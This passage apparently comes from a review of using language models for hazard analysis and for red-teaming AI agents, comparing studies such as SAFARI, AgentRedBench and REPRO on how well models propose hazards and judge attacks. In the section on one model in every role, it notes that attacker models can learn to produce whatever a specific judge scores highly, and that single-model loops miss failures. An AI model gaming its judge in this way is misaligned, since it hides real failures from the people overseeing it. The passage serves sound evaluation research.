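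The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS puts more weight on the workflow than on clever prompts. Its paper *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* argues that a language model's free-form answers are inconsistent, hard to trace back to their inputs and hard to review. The institute's tool first turns a short description of the system into a list of requirements, which an engineer corrects. The model then proposes hazards in a fixed format, guided by standard categories, and the engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant hazards. A related tool from the institute also looks up relevant safety knowledge and adds it to the prompt.

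The workflow seems sensible, especially the early checkpoint, because an error in the description would otherwise spread to every hazard. But Fraunhofer reports no measurements, so it's unclear how many more valid hazards the workflow produces.

### Newer models

Lee and colleagues' results may be out of date, since GPT-4o came out in 2024. The best test with newer models is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,000 cases from real automotive hazard studies, all about a car that accelerates when it shouldn't. It gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, the details of each situation and asked for the hazardous event, the harm and the people at risk. A judge model compared their answers with the experts'.

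The models named nearly everyone at risk, and GPT-5.5 scored from 0.94 to 0.98 out of 1 on this. But the best score for the chain of events leading to the accident was 0.200. The typical error was leaving out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility.

That score is probably too harsh. In one example, the experts described a downhill road and a car 33 metres ahead, and the model lost points for a vaguer description. The situation as printed in the paper includes the distance but not the slope, so the model could hardly have known that the road went downhill. The model's omission of the distance still matters, because a 33-metre gap gives the driver a chance to brake.

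The models were also poor at rating risks. A few simple rules did better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt at judging whether people could avoid the accident. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of cases they wrongly rated as needing no special safety measures from 14.9% to 41.0%. A team that lets a model prune the hazards it lists could lose many useful ones.

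A fixed structure can at least stop a model from skipping parts of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for STPA, the method that looks for unsafe commands. The model lists who controls what, and ordinary code then creates four slots for each command, one for each way it can be unsafe. The model has to fill every slot or explain why it doesn't apply.

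Even so, the results depended heavily on the model. For three systems, including a car's emergency brakes, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe commands and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The slots ensure that the model considers each command it lists, but any command it leaves off the list gets no slots.

Stronger models may overlook fewer safeguards. Tetteh and colleagues had derived eight safeguards for AI hazard-analysis tools, such as keeping a log of every model call. They then had models analyse the design of the researchers' own tool. A pair that included Claude Opus 4.8 found all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together found three. The stronger pair also found all eight for a second tool whose description didn't mention several of them. This is encouraging, but matches were identified by keyword search, and the score couldn't reflect safeguards that both the researchers and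 the models overlooked.

### One model in every role

When one model writes the seeds, runs the tests and judges the results, it may overlook the same things at all three stages. In AlphaPetri's pilot, two models wrote the seeds, and one of them also served as the judge and the other as the auditor. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge.

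The most direct test of such an arrangement covers only the judge. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) had GPT-5.4 rejudge 178 attempts in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had been the attacker, the target and the judge. In 92.1% of attempts, the two judges gave the same verdict on whether harm had occurred. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 classified the attempt as harmful where Haiku had recorded a failed attack.

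Dingeto and Leeney conclude, reasonably, that Haiku wasn't exaggerating its own success. The same result is less reassuring for a developer who wants to find failures. A judge from another company flagged 11 possible failures that the single-model loop would have discarded, and no person checked which judgment was correct.

Their scenarios also show how one model's limits can shape a benchmark. They started with 1,731 candidates and kept the 215 in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly worked. This would have removed any scenario in which the attack failed on Haiku but would have worked on other models, before those models were tested.

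Many re-checks can't find this kind of omission. *REPRO* (2026) acknowledges that its second scoring covered only attacks that the first judge had already accepted. Such a check can reveal false alarms but not successful attacks that the first judge wrongly rejected. Another problem arises when the judge's scores also steer the attacker, as in *AMT-X* (2026), because the attacker can learn to produce whatever that particular judge scores highly.

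Wu and colleagues tested for a different bias, whether a judge favours models from its own family. They had a Qwen model and GPT-5.5 each judge the output of two other Qwen models, and the two judges agreed with human experts about equally well. But both judges were given the experts' answers, so they didn't have to notice on their own what was missing. A judge in a red-teaming loop usually has no expert answers to compare against.

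Using models from different companies doesn't always help, because they can miss the same hazards. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave readings from several safety sensors to five models from five makers, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models almost always noticed when one sensor exceeded its limit. When several readings were high but all were below their limits, none of the models warned consistently. These are older or smaller models, and newer ones may do better. HAZOP has the same gap with combinations of deviations, so a model and a human team could both miss them.

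A constructed example suggests where a second opinion is most useful. Suppose the invoice agent has 40 kinds of failure, and a model can neither propose nor recognise 10 of them. Working alone, it finds at most 30. Bringing in another model as the judge won't recover the 10, because nobody proposes them. Bringing in another model to write seeds might. If the second model also misses 10 kinds, unrelated to the first 10, the expected number that neither proposes is

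$$40\times\frac{10}{40}\times\frac{10}{40}=2.5$$

If both models miss the same 10, the second adds nothing. When a failure leaves a trace, a simple rule can serve as the judge. For example, counting the payments in the ledger will catch a double payment even if no model has identified the cause.

None of these studies has tested the whole loop. A good test would have several models and several people write seeds for the same agent, run all the seeds with the same attacker, and use a rule or human reviewers to count the kinds of failure each author's seeds exposed. This would show how much the models' lists overlap and which kinds of failure only the human-written seeds exposed.

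### Speed and local knowledge

The strongest argument for model-written seeds is that they take little money or time to produce. Lee and colleagues' cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report generating about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, whereas a HAZOP team can need dozens of meetings for one plant. A model can also redo the whole table whenever the company changes a tool, which a team of engineers won't do every week.

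Much of the work then shifts to checking. If an expert spends two minutes on each of those 200 rows, the review takes nearly seven hours. If only 19% to 37% of the rows are valid, it yields 38 to 74 usable hazards, which is still a good result for a day's work. Liang and Sin also want engineers to spend their time on review, though they had few real industrial studies to check their rows against.

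Models can also notice things that experts overlook. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a test whose official solution silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models in the study caught the error, which the experts had missed.

The case for using experts is weaker where their knowledge is already written down. A company can give a model its incident reports, its tool descriptions and the bank's documentation, and the model will probably read them more thoroughly than a committee would. The ImpossibleBench result suggests that even a short document can make a big difference.

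The company can't hand over knowledge that nobody has written down, including the many incidents that staff never report. For example, the finance manager may approve everything on Friday afternoons without looking, or one supplier may always send the same invoice twice. An accountant who works there could turn either fact into a seed in a minute. A model with the full incident file might never come up with them, or might list them among 200 other rows, where only the accountant would recognise them as true.
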